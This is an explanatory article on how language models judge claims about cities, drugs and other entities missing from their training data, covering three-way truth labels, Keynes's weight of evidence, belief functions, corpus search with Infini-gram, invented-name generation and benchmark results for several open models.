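# How language models respond to claims about entities absent from their training data

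## What it means for a claim to fall outside a model's knowledge

A large language model produces text by predicting which words come next, based on patterns in the text it was trained on. When asked about a city, person, drug or event that its training text never mentioned, it will often produce an answer anyway. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". This is false, since Bissau is the capital of Guinea-Bissau, in West Africa. But a model whose training text contained nothing about Bissau has no grounds for accepting or rejecting the claim.

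The Bissau example is hypothetical, because developers train current models on a large part of the public web, where a national capital almost certainly appears many times. A village with a few hundred inhabitants, or a drug that a company named last month, would be a more likely real case. Bissau is still a convenient example because its location is easy to check.

A language model processes and generates text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For any stretch of text, it computes a next-token probability for each token in its vocabulary, an estimate of how likely that token is to follow. The model learns to make these estimates in pretraining, when developers repeatedly adjust its numerical parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token across a huge collection of text. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on examples of instructions and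 conversations, so that it answers a question instead of merely continuing it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call models without instruction tuning "default" models and models with it "chat" models. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally, at each layer and for each token, as it processes text.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token and has no separate output for not knowing. After "The city of Bissau is in", the probabilities across the vocabulary add up to one whether or not the training text mentioned Bissau. Some continuation always has the highest probability, and it may well be the name of a country.

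### Three labels instead of two

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use the term "internal probabilistic knowledge" for what a model retained from its training, and they define three labels by reference to it. Write $s(\varphi)$ for the support that this internal knowledge gives to a statement $\varphi$, and $t$ for a threshold. Then the statement is

- true for the model if $s(\varphi)$ reaches $t$,
- false for the model if the support for its negation, $s(\text{not } \varphi)$, reaches $t$,
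- neither if both fall short of $t$.

A statement about something absent from the model's internal knowledge therefore counts as neither, because the model lacks the information that would settle it.

These labels can differ from the ones that people assign. People label a statement by checking the world or a reference work; Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad took their city statements from GeoNames, a geographical database. By that standard, "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, whatever a model has learned. The label based on a model's knowledge depends on its training text. If that text repeated a mistake often enough, the model may strongly support a statement that people rightly mark as false. If the text left Bissau out, the label is neither true nor false.

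The difference matters when someone scores an answer. A tester who marks answers against the map will count "false" as correct for the Bissau claim, whether the model gave that answer because it retained the location of Bissau or because it tends to answer "false" when it has no relevant information.

### The trouble with ordinary probability

Interpreting "support" as probability fails for unseen cities. Under that interpretation, a claim would count as true when the model gives it a very high probability, false when the probability is very low, and neither when it is in between.

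There are about 200 countries. Suppose someone hears a city's name for the first time and treats every country as equally likely to contain it. The chance that the city is in any one named country is 1/200, or 0.5%, and the chance that it isn't is 99.5%. (For Congo, the chance is 1% if we count both countries that share the name.) Under the three-way definition with a 95% threshold, the claim that the city is in a named country therefore counts as "false", even though the person knows nothing about the city.

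Treating all countries as equally likely is crude. China has far more cities than Malta, and a town that never appeared in web text is probably more likely to be in a country that produces little of it. A better estimate would be above or below 0.5% depending on the country, but for nearly every country the negation would still be much more likely to be true.

The problem is general. With $N$ equally likely alternatives, the negation of any one of them has probability $1 - 1/N$, which reaches the threshold $t$ once $N$ is at least $1/(1-t)$. For a threshold of 90%, ten alternatives are enough. If the question is instead whether the unknown city has an even number of inhabitants, there are only two alternatives, each with probability 50%, and the label is "neither". The person is equally ignorant about the city in both cases. Only the number of possible answers differs, and that number doesn't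 depend on how much anyone has learned about the city.

The 99.5% is a good reason to bet against Congo, but it can't mark the boundary of what a person knows, because it would be much the same for a city they had read nothing about as for one they had read a little about. For "neither" to mark that boundary, support has to be a quantity for which a claim and its negation can both score low. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad list the idea that the two scores must sum to one among the flawed assumptions behind earlier methods of reading truth from a model.

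### Support that need not add up to one

Philosophers and statisticians wanted such a quantity long before language models. Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, separated the probability of an argument from what he called its weight. Probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, while weight depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. New relevant evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always increases the weight.

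Keynes gives an example with two urns. The first holds black and white balls in equal numbers, and the person drawing knows this. The second holds them in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half for both urns, but the conclusion has more weight for the first. Next-token probabilities can hide the same difference. A model might split its prediction evenly between two countries because its training text placed a border town in each equally often, or because it had no information about the town's location. The probabilities would look the same in either case.

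Keynes distinguished the weight of evidence from probability. He rejected the idea that a well-founded estimate is more likely to be the right one, because a probability states how strongly particular evidence supports a conclusion and remains correct about that evidence even after better evidence arrives. By this reasoning, the 0.5% for Congo is not a mistake, though it rests on very little evidence.

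Weight cannot be used directly in the three-way definition, however, because the definition needs separate figures for a claim and its negation. Keynes concluded that the arguments for each seem always to have the same weight, since whatever brings us nearer to settling one brings us equally near to settling the other. Weight could still serve as a first test. A claim with too little weight would be labelled "neither", however lopsided its probability, and a claim with enough weight would go on to a test of probability. But weight is hard to measure. Keynes thought that people could compare weights only in a restricted class of cases, and he was not sure that the theory had much practical significance. Almost a century later, Peden (2018), in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*, still found no accepted way to formalise it. Peden defends a proposal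 by the philosopher Henry Kyburg, who measured weight by the imprecision of a probability, so that a probability known only to lie in some wide range would have little weight behind it.

Belief functions do supply the two separate figures. They belong to the Dempster-Shafer theory, and as Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, recounts, the book that launched it had by then been in print for 40 years. The method starts from the set of all possible answers, here the 200 countries. A person has one unit of belief to hand out, and may place portions of it on any subsets of that set. A portion on a single country represents evidence for that country. A portion on a larger subset represents evidence that the answer lies somewhere inside it, with no indication of where. The degree of belief in a claim $A$ then adds up the portions $m(B)$ on all subsets $B$ that lie wholly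 within $A$:

$$\mathrm{Bel}(A) = \sum_{B \subseteq A} m(B)$$

Any portion of belief assigned to a subset that lies partly inside $A$ and partly outside it counts towards neither $A$ nor its negation. The degrees of belief in $A$ and in its negation can therefore add up to less than one.

A person may be certain that an unfamiliar city lies in one of 200 countries but have no idea which. This person assigns their entire unit of belief to the full set of 200 countries. Their degree of belief is 1 for "it lies in some country", but 0 for both "it lies in Congo" and "it does not lie in Congo". Ordinary probability can't express this combination, because the probabilities of the 200 mutually exclusive alternatives must add up to 1.

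Suppose next that a traveller, whom this person considers reliable with probability 0.9, reports that the city is in Congo. The person now assigns 0.9 to Congo and leaves the other 0.1 on the full set, since an unreliable traveller might still be right by luck. The report gives no reason to believe that the city is elsewhere.

| State of information | In Congo | Not in Congo | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
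| Ordinary probability, no information | 0.005 | 0.995 | 1 |
| Belief function, no information | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Belief function, after the traveller's report | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the two rows for belief functions give "neither" and "true". The sum in the last column behaves rather like Keynes's weight: it starts at zero and rises as evidence comes in.

Defenders of ordinary probability can keep the 0.5% and describe ignorance by how easily new evidence would change it. A single atlas entry would move it to almost zero or almost one, whereas a well-supported probability would barely change. This also works, but it requires a second number alongside the probability, so the probability alone still doesn't represent ignorance. None of this implies that language models compute belief functions internally. The three-way definition needs some measure of support that can be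 low for both a claim and its negation, and belief functions are one worked-out example.

### Four cases

A claim can lack support in several ways, and it helps to keep them apart.

The simplest case is a name that never appeared in the training data. If the name belongs to a city in Congo, the model may have learned a lot about Congo and about cities in general, but its training connected none of it with that city.

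A name can also appear in a model's training data without the relation that a claim is about, so a familiar name doesn't guarantee that the claim falls within the model's knowledge. For example, a town might appear only in football results, so that the model retains something about the town's club but nothing about its country. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wrote statements about which drug treats which disease, and they dropped a pair if either name was missing from word-frequency lists drawn from large text collections. This makes it fairly likely that both names appeared in the models' training data, but it can't establish that they appeared in the same sentence.

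Claims that a model could infer are harder to classify. Suppose one training document puts a village in a certain district, a second puts the district in Guinea-Bissau, and no document mentions the village and the country together. Whether the claim "The village is in Guinea-Bissau" has support depends on whether internal knowledge includes only facts stated in the training data or also what follows from them. If only stated facts counted, most ordinary false claims would become neither statements. Hardly any text contains the sentence "Riga is not in Estonia", so a model that rejects the claim that Riga is in Estonia presumably relies on text that places Riga in Latvia, together with the general rule that a city lies in one country. The definition therefore has to count some inference as support, and the sensible limit is probably what the model can actually infer, which will differ between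 models and between questions. Even the inference about Riga can fail, since different cities can share a name. GeoNames lists some names under several countries, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad included a city-country pair for each.

In the remaining case, the entity does not exist. Testers often use invented names, such as the city of "Staakess" in Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, because no training text could have described the place. Philosophers have argued for more than a century over whether a sentence like "The city of Staakess is in Congo" is false or has something else wrong with it.

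In *On Denoting*, Russell (1905) analysed the sentence "The present King of France is bald", written when France had no king. He took it to claim that there is exactly one present King of France and that this person is bald. The first part is false, so the whole claim is false. He treated names such as Apollo the same way, after replacing them with descriptions such as "the sun-god". By this method, "Staakess is in Congo" means "There is exactly one city called Staakess, and it is in Congo", which is false because there is no such city. The negation, "Staakess is not in Congo", is ambiguous. It is false if it means that the city exists and lies elsewhere, but true if it means only that no such city lies in Congo.

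Strawson (1950), in *On Referring*, disagreed with Russell. Cohen (2008) explains that for Russell, "The king of France is bald" entails "There is a king of France", so the first sentence is false if there is no king, whereas for Strawson the first presupposes the second. On Strawson's view, someone who uses the phrase when there is no king has not referred to anyone, and in the words of *Strawson on Referring*, a summary of the article, "the question of truth or falsity cannot even arise". The sentence about Staakess would then have no truth value.

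Ordinary judgments do not settle whether a claim about a nonexistent entity is false or, as Strawson held, neither true nor false, because they vary with the sentence. PhilPapers' *Presuppositional account of descriptions* notes that many people find Strawson's view plausible for "The King of France is bald" but much less plausible for "The King of France is sitting in that chair", which one can check by looking at the chair. Claims about location seem closer to the second case, since one could go through a list of the cities in Congo and fail to find Staakess. TenSmeyer reports in *Truth and Logical Structure in Strawson's Early Work* that Russell dismissed how to use the word "false" as "purely a verbal question".

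The dispute matters for testing language models because it affects whether simply answering "false" counts as an error. For the Staakess claim, that answer is right on Russell's view but wrong on Strawson's. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad can avoid taking sides because their label describes what the model has learned. If a model's training data mentioned neither Staakess nor a particular real village, the model is in the same position towards both, and claims about either get the label "neither". A model with good evidence that Staakess does not exist, perhaps from a complete gazetteer it had retained, would be in a different position and could call the claim false, as Russell's view allows. This is one reason for caution about substituting invented names for real unseen ones, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad themselves say that such substitutes need further validation.

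### What a name can give away

A name that is absent from a model's training text usually still gives the model some information. The model reads names as tokens, often fragments, so a new name can overlap with names in that text. Suppose the text mentioned the country Guinea-Bissau but never its capital, Bissau. The model would still have been trained on the word "Bissau". A guess that the city is in Guinea-Bissau would be correct and would also count against the claim about Congo.

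Most hints are weaker. Suppose, as an invented example, that a certain ending is 20 times as common among the cities of one country as among cities elsewhere. If the odds that an unfamiliar city is in that country are 1 to 199 before considering the ending, the ending raises them to 20 to 199, or a probability of about 9%. That is much higher than the initial 0.5% but still far too low to call the claim true. Spelling can also mislead, as with the town of Cuba, which is in Missouri. City names that testers invent from the letter sequences of real ones also carry hints from spelling.

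Whether an entity is unseen is a separate question from whether a claim about it lacks all support. A weak hint leaves the support for both the claim and its negation below any reasonable threshold, so the label remains "neither". A hint as strong as the one in the name "Guinea-Bissau" might raise the support for one of them above the threshold.

### Familiar facts in unfamiliar wording

Researchers often call inputs that differ from the training text "out of distribution". The term covers both a claim about a city absent from that text and a well-known fact written with typing errors, but the two pose different problems.

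Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, studied the wording. They took statements from four standard test collections and altered them with typing errors, stray punctuation, the inverted word order of the film character Yoda, or a translation into French or Spanish. They also negated statements, which reverses the truth value but leaves the subject matter alone. To estimate how far each version had drifted from the training text, they used perplexity, a measure built from next-token probabilities:

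$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $P(u_i \mid u_{<i})$ is the probability the model assigned to each token given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. Perplexity is higher for text that is harder for the model to predict. The measure is indirect, but for OLMo, a family of models with public training data, Haller and colleagues found that it correlated strongly with how often the statements' word sequences occurred in that data.

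Haller and colleagues then tested how well they could still tell true statements from false ones, partly using probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. On the original versions of a set of simple true-or-false statements, the methods scored at least 0.96 with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores fell as perplexity rose. The probes' unfamiliarity with the new wording can't explain the drop, because they were trained as well as tested on the altered statements. The drop was about as steep on questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. Translation lowered scores a lot without measurably raising perplexity, while negation made little difference to one of the probes.

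These results concern facts that the training text, in many cases, did contain. When a change in wording makes true and false claims harder to separate, the model still retains the relevant information, and returning to the plain wording makes the claims separable again. Rephrasing a claim about Bissau would not help if the training text never mentioned the city. Perplexity alone does not distinguish the two situations, because an unfamiliar name is also hard to predict and tends to raise it. The two situations can also overlap, since a typing error in a familiar city's name may produce a string of tokens that never appeared as a name in the training text.

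## Choosing or inventing entities the model has not seen

A tester needs an entity the model has not seen, but most developers don't publish their training text, and the published collections can run to trillions of tokens. The tester can search one of those collections for a name, pick something that came into existence after the model's training, estimate from indirect signs how familiar a name is to the model, or invent a name.

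### Counting a name in the training text

To count how often an entity's name appears in training data, researchers need a model whose developers released that data. The OLMo models are the usual choice. OLMo-7B, an early one, was trained on Dolma v1.7, a corpus of web pages, academic papers, code and books. *Infini-gram* (2024) introduced a search engine that can count how often an exact string of tokens occurs in that corpus.

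Infini-gram uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted in dictionary order by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a name are therefore next to each other in the list. The program finds the first and last by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search, and their places in the list give the count. The Dolma v1.7 index covers about 2.6 trillion tokens, according to *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026). Narrowing a list of that length to one entry takes about 42 halvings, so searches are fast. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) reports about thirty milliseconds per query for two other indexes.

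Jung and Gonen (2026) used this method to check names they had invented for *PHANTOMBENCH*. Infini-gram is case-sensitive, so they searched for each name as generated, in uppercase, in title case and in lowercase, and discarded any name with a match.

The method also works for real entities. A tester could look for a real village whose name has no matches in the corpus. A claim about which country the village is in would then be absent from the corpus, as far as the search shows, but still easy to check on a map. The same kind of search finds rare entities. *LUMOS* (2026) sampled entities whose names occur exactly once in the training text of OLMo 2, a later model.

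An entity with a count of zero may still appear in the training data. An exact search for "Vienna" misses "Wien" and "Bécs", the city's German and Hungarian names, along with every misspelling. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* therefore treats the count as a lower bound. For OLMo 2, the index also omits the separate collection used at the end of pretraining. Chat models also learn from instruction data, which has to be searched separately. If the index is down or the query is malformed, the search returns nothing, which is easy to mistake for a count of zero. A tester should at least search for "Paris" in the same session to confirm that the index is working.

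The count can also be too high. A search for Reading, a town in England, turns up every sentence that begins with the verb.

Software that links each mention to a particular entity helps with both problems. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to count how often an entity occurs under all its names separately from how often one spelling occurs. *LMEnt* (2025) indexes 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities, including phrases such as "the city" that refer back to a name. It also provides models trained on the same text, but that text has only 3.6 billion tokens, about 1/700 the size of the Dolma index, and the largest model has 1 billion parameters.

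Linking software makes mistakes too. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* dropped entities with a count of zero, partly because a zero might reflect a linking failure or a gap in the text searched. Its counts for OLMo 2 came from a random tenth of the documents, and a name that occurs in ten documents has a 35% chance of being missing from such a sample ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). Dropping the zeros did little harm to a study of how frequency affects accuracy, but someone looking for unseen entities needs those cases.

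Researchers cannot search the training data of most models for an entity. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, for example, had no access to the training data of the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models they tested. Even when the data is open, search tools may not yet cover it. When *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) was written, Infini-gram had no programming interface for the data of OLMo 3.

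### Entities newer than the model

A model can't have read about something that nobody had yet planned, named or described when its training text was collected. *LUMOS* tests OLMo 2 on events after 25 March 2025, which it gives as the model's release cutoff. Such questions concern real things with natural names, and the answers are true or false in the ordinary way. The method also works for models with secret training data if the developer gives a reliable cutoff date. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest this method as a more natural source of examples for future work.

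The date alone doesn't guarantee that the answer is new to the model, because people write about many events before they happen and some answers are easy to predict. *LUMOS* therefore separates the questions chosen by date alone from a subset also filtered by the model's failures. A filter that removes every question the model answers correctly removes lucky guesses along with leaked answers, so the remaining questions can't show how often the model guesses right.

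A more basic difficulty is that new events usually involve old entities. A country that held an election last month isn't new, and most of the candidates probably aren't either. New cities are rare, and governments tend to name them early. Indonesia announced the name of its planned capital, Nusantara, in January 2022, long before the city was ready to replace Jakarta as the capital. A renamed city is still an old entity. New drugs and companies are more promising, but the next model's training text will probably mention them.

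### Estimating familiarity from indirect signs

Popularity is the easiest sign to measure. A tester can use a city's population, or look a name up in word-frequency lists, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did to drop obscure drugs and diseases. This works reasonably well for finding entities that a model has probably seen, but badly for finding ones it has not. A name that occurs once in every billion tokens is very rare by most standards, yet would appear about 2,600 times in a corpus the size of the Dolma index.

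Token probabilities and the perplexity computed from them come from the model itself, but they don't distinguish unfamiliar names from misspelt familiar ones. The model can also give a fairly high probability to an unfamiliar name made of ordinary words.

A tester can estimate whether a model retained a fact by asking about it repeatedly. For example, the tester might ask which country a city is in twenty times, with some randomness in the model's word choice. If the answers scatter over nine countries, the model probably retained nothing about the city's location. Researchers who study fine-tuning use a similar idea to sort facts by how well a model has learned them before fine-tuning. Repeated questioning measures what the model retained rather than what appeared in its training data, which is useful because a name that occurred once in training may have left no usable trace.

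Consistent answers are harder to interpret. A model asked which country the invented city of Norminsk is in might answer "Russia" twenty times out of twenty because of the name's ending. It would also be circular to choose entities because the model answers inconsistently about them and then present that inconsistency as a finding about unseen entities.

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) preferred invented entities to obscure real ones. Obscure real entities have the advantage of real locations and natural names, but nobody could establish whether they had occurred in the training text of the models tested.

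### Inventing names from letter groups

An invented name can be used with any model, including one whose training data is secret, and a tester can produce hundreds in seconds. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used a Markov chain, a random process in which the next step depends only on the current state. Here the state is a short group of letters. The program splits real names into overlapping groups, counts which group follows which, and turns the counts into probabilities:

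$$T(j \mid i) = \frac{\mathrm{count}(i \to j)}{\sum_{x} \mathrm{count}(i \to x)}$$

$T(j \mid i)$ is the probability that group $j$ comes next when the current group is $i$. The sum in the denominator runs over every group $x$ that follows $i$ in the real names.

An example with three real cities and groups of two letters is small enough to do by hand. Palermo splits into pa, al, le, er, rm, mo. Salerno splits into sa, al, le, er, rn, no, and Paderborn into pa, ad, de, er, rb, bo, or, rn. Most pairs have only one possible successor. For instance, "le" always follows "al". The table shows the places where the program has a choice.

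| Current pair | Next pair | Count | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start of name) | pa | 2 | 2/3 |
| (start of name) | sa | 1 | 1/3 |
| pa | al | 1 | 1/2 |
| pa | ad | 1 | 1/2 |
| er | rm | 1 | 1/3 |
| er | rn | 1 | 1/3 |
| er | rb | 1 | 1/3 |
| rn | no | 1 | 1/2 |
| rn | (end of name) | 1 | 1/2 |

To make a name, the program starts at the top and draws at random. If it draws "sa", the pairs "al", "le" and "er" must follow. Suppose it then draws "rb", which leads to "bo", "or" and "rn", and finally draws "no". The result is Salerborno, which has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/18.

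This table can produce 15 different names. Three are the originals, which come up in 2/9 of all draws. Ten others, such as Salermo and Padermo, differ from one of the originals by only one or two characters. Of the remaining two, Padern is a village in the south of France, so only Salerborno is left.

To invent city names, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad fed their generator all the city names they had collected from GeoNames, including ones left out of the dataset, and built new names from groups of three letters. For countries they used groups of two. (Dies and colleagues, who reuse the data, mention only groups of two.) They faced a trade-off, because longer groups produce more natural names but copy real ones more often.

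They then removed every name that matched a main or alternative name in GeoNames. Next they searched Google for "city" or "country" followed by each remaining name, and removed the name if the results showed a real place whose name differed by only one or two characters.

| Invented names | Generated | Left after GeoNames | Left after web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 500 | 310 | 219 |
| Countries | 250 | 238 | 138 |

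Of the 500 invented cities, 190 (38%) had the name of a real place. The researchers also added a word such as "West", "Island" or "Republic of" to a country's name with a probability of 25%. They then assigned cities to countries at random, which gave 876 statements like "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" and 876 more with "not". Since 876 is four times 219, each city presumably appears with about four countries. Staakess, for example, is also placed in Soldovadago.

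The real cities in the City Locations dataset have at least 30,000 inhabitants. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad took the 700 largest and drew another 700 at random from the rest. They paired each city with its correct country and with a randomly chosen wrong one, and wrote each pairing with and without "not".

| Label | Without "not" | With "not" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1,392 | 1,376 | 2,768 |
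| False | 1,358 | 1,374 | 2,732 |
| Neither | 876 | 876 | 1,752 |

Half of the real cities in City Locations are among the largest in the world, and the rest are at least decent-sized towns, so they contrast sharply with the invented ones. It includes no real villages that might appear once or never in a model's training data, so it can't show whether a model treats such places like the invented Staakess.

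### What can go wrong with an invented name

Filters that keep out real places also tend to favour odd names, because they remove any name that closely resembles a real one. Salermo, for example, looks like a city name but is too close to Salerno. A model or a probe might then react to strange spelling rather than to the absence of knowledge.

The drug names in the same study show how a filter can introduce such a difference. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used a program that recognises chemical names in text. They kept real drug names only if the program marked them as chemicals, and removed any invented names that it marked. This was a sensible way to exclude real substances, but it also means that the program can separate all the real drug names in the dataset from the invented ones. Any other system that picks up the same spelling cues could do this too, without knowing anything about medicine.

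One safeguard would be to train a simple classifier on spelling alone. If it can tell real names from invented ones, a probe's good score might reflect spelling rather than the model's lack of knowledge about the entity. Another approach is to build names from real words, as Jung and Gonen did for part of their collection. This keeps the spelling normal, but the words can give away the answer. For example, their invented "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" strongly suggests that the festival is in Melbourne.

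Checks against reference works have gaps as well. For their dataset of word definitions, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared invented nouns with English word lists, whereas many language models have read dozens of languages. A string that means nothing in English could be a Dutch verb or a Finnish surname. The follow-up study *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) dealt with this risk for words from fictional languages, such as Dothraki, by leaving out any that also occur in a natural language. (Words and places from fiction serve a different purpose there: Bikini Bottom doesn't exist, but a model has probably read about it.)

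An invented name can also end up in later training data. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad put their datasets on a public website, so a later model may well have been trained on the claim that Staakess is in Marbate. It might then classify the claim as true, with some justification given its internal knowledge. To address this problem, Jung and Gonen provide their procedure for making names so that others can generate new ones. That seems the right approach, provided that testers generate new names instead of downloading the old list.

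None of these precautions proves that an invented string is absent from the training data. Dies and colleagues write that they cannot guarantee this for every string because they cannot fully inspect the data. They treat the statements as deliberately unfamiliar claims "rather than as a direct test of training-data absence". This modest reading fits what the filters can establish. If a name like Staakess did appear in the data by accident, it was probably as a username or a typing error, from which the model would learn nothing about a city.

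### The missing half of the design

In City Locations, every "neither" statement pairs an invented city with an invented country, and every other statement pairs a real city with a real country. If a model responds differently to the two groups, the cause could be the unfamiliar city, the unfamiliar country or the combination. City Locations has no statements like "The city of Bissau is in Congo", which pairs a city that may be absent from a model's training data with a country that is certainly in it.

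To separate these, a tester would need to vary the city and the country independently:

| | Known country | Invented country |
|---|---|---|
| **Known city** | "The city of Riga is located in Estonia." (false) | "The city of Riga is located in Marbate." (false) |
| **Invented city** | "The city of Staakess is located in Congo." (neither) | "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." (neither) |

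The Bissau case belongs in the bottom left cell. The top right cell is useful because its label differs from what one might expect from the strange name. A model that has retained Riga's location can reject the claim about Marbate even if Marbate was absent from its training data.

Suppose a model can answer "true", "false" or "cannot tell", and it answers "cannot tell" for 5% of the statements in the top left cell, 85% in the top right, 10% in the bottom left and 90% in the bottom right. This model is mostly reacting to strange country names. With a known country, an unfamiliar city raises the figure by only 5 percentage points, so the model would still answer "true" or "false" to nine out of ten claims like the one about Bissau. If the top right and bottom left figures were swapped, the model would be good at noticing unfamiliar cities. City Locations would give the same 5% and 90% in both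 cases, and those two figures alone would suggest that the model is excellent at noticing missing knowledge.

The ambiguity affects probes too. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train their own probe to look for its signal in the last part of the sentence, which names the country. The activations there also carry information about the city, because the model has already processed it. So the probe may well be detecting that the model lacks information about the city, but it could do well on these statements just by recognising an invented country.

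The tester should include both countries that are common in the training text and countries that are uncommon. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts 215 countries and territories in the corpus of an OLMo 2 model and finds that names such as the United States and France appear very often, while the vast majority appear far less. The researchers expect that a model choosing between two entities may lean towards the more frequent one. A model might likewise accept "Staakess is in France" more readily than "Staakess is in Malawi" because France appears more often in the training text. The tester should also pair the countries with the invented cities at random, so that hints from spelling don't all point the same way.

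With an OLMo model, the tester could add a third row of claims about real villages that have no matches in the training corpus. These claims would have correct answers, and comparing them with the claims about invented cities would show whether names like Staakess are good substitutes for real names the model has not seen.

It is unclear whether anyone has tested all four cells together. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) comes close to the bottom left one. It fine-tuned models on the distances between known cities and a city that appeared only under a code name, such as "City 50337" for Paris, then asked them to choose which real country City 50337 was in. Before fine-tuning, the code name gave no information about the location. Yet when the options were France and the countries closest to it, the question was too easy even for models without the fine-tuning, because they strongly preferred the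 country in the middle of the group. The researchers fixed this by building the options around Belgium, whose closest neighbours include France. Anyone who tests invented cities against known countries with multiple-choice questions would have to watch for the same problem, since a model can pick the expected answer from the list of countries alone.

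## Asking the model whether the claim is true

The most direct test is to show the model a statement and ask whether it is correct. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did this with a multiple-choice prompt that has six numbered answers, which they map to labels as follows.

| Number | Answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The statement is correct. | True |
| 2 | The statement is incorrect. | False |
| 3 | I do not have sufficient knowledge. | Neither |
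| 4 | The statement is too ambiguous. | Neither |
| 5 | All of the above. | Invalid |
| 6 | None of the above. | Invalid |

The prompt ends with "The final answer is", so the next token should be a number. The researchers did not let the model write a reply. They read the probabilities of the numbers, added those of 3 and 4 together, and took the label with the highest total. Any probability on 5, 6 or a token outside the list counts as a failure to follow the instructions. (They call this outcome "abstain", but a model that declines to judge would choose answer 3, so "invalid" is less confusing.)

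Adding the probabilities of answers 3 and 4 can change the result. If a model gives 40% to answer 2 ("incorrect"), 30% to answer 3 and 20% to answer 4, the label is "neither" because answers 3 and 4 total 50%, even though "incorrect" is the most likely single answer.

The chat models also received an instruction describing them as fact-checking experts with comprehensive knowledge, which may well discourage answer 3. They also had to answer without first working through the question.

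### Results for invented cities

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad put this question to 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, all released in 2024. The table shows results for eleven of them on City Locations. The second and third columns give the share of correct verdicts on real cities. The last three show the verdicts on invented cities in invented countries, where the expected label is "neither".

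| Model | Real, true: "true" | Real, false: "false" | Invented: "true" | Invented: "false" | Invented: "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, chat | 93% | 85% | 4% | 84% | 13% |
| Bio-Medical-Llama 8B, chat | 89% | 94% | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 95% | 97% | 8% | 65% | 27% |
| Llama3-Med42 8B, chat | 96% | 96% | 22% | 64% | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, default | 29% | 89% | 43% | 57% | 0% |
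| Qwen 2.5 7B, chat | 89% | 98% | 2% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, default | 95% | 98% | 4% | 47% | 49% |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | 98% | 97% | 6% | 45% | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, chat | 93% | 98% | 0% | 28% | 71% |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 88% | 9% | 8% | 0% | 90% |
| Gemma 2 9B, default | 50% | 53% | 5% | 0% | 93% |

Most of the chat models were good at judging statements about real cities but called most statements about invented cities false, even though they could have chosen "I do not have sufficient knowledge". Two default models, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, never gave a valid answer about any city.

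The two models at the bottom of the table look best on invented cities, but they also overused "neither" for real ones. The default Gemma 2 9B chose it for about 40% of statements about real cities, and the Mistral chat model for half of the false ones. A model's preferred label can also change with the subject. For invented drugs, the same Gemma model answered "true" 57% of the time and "neither" only 24%.

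The Qwen 2.5 14B chat model has the best combined record. It called almost none of the statements about invented cities true, but it still called 28% of them false. That is about 490 statements if the researchers ran all 1,752, or about 130 if they ran only the quarter or so reserved for testing.

### Why a model might answer "false"

At least three things could explain these verdicts. The model may tend to answer "false" regardless of the statement. It may infer that the city is probably in some other country, as in the 200-country calculation. Or it may treat claims about nonexistent places as false, as Russell did.

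Negated statements help to separate the explanations. Suppose a tester takes 100 statements that place an unseen city in a named country, and adds a second version of each with "not". Three simple models would respond like this:

| Model | 100 affirmative statements | 100 negated statements | Total "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "false" | 100 "false" | 100 "false" | 200 |
| Infers that the city is not there | 100 "false" | 100 "true" | 100 |
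| Abstains | 100 "neither" | 100 "neither" | 0 |

The first two models look identical on the affirmative statements, but their answers to the negated ones show that the first repeats the same label even when the statement is negated, while the second reaches a consistent conclusion.

The second model would also do very well if the tester scored its answers against a map. If the cities are real but unseen, and all the affirmative statements name the wrong country, the second model scores 100%, the first 50% and the third 0%, although none of them has any information about the cities. To catch this, the tester should include affirmative statements that name the right country, which the second model would also reject.

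Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's published percentages combine affirmative and negated statements about invented cities, in equal numbers. A model that relied only on inference would call about as many of these statements true as false. The Qwen 2.5 14B chat model called 28% false and almost none true, so inference alone can't explain its answers. It might have rejected some affirmative statements by inference and answered "neither" to their negations, but the combined percentages aren't enough to tell whether it did.

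The Llama 3.2 3B chat model and Bio-Medical-Llama were among the models that answered "false" most often. The Llama chat model called 84 out of every 100 statements false. Only 50 of every 100 were affirmative, so at least 34 of the statements it called false were negated. It therefore rejected at least 68% of the negated statements, the opposite of what the inference predicts. By the same calculation, Bio-Medical-Llama rejected at least 64%.

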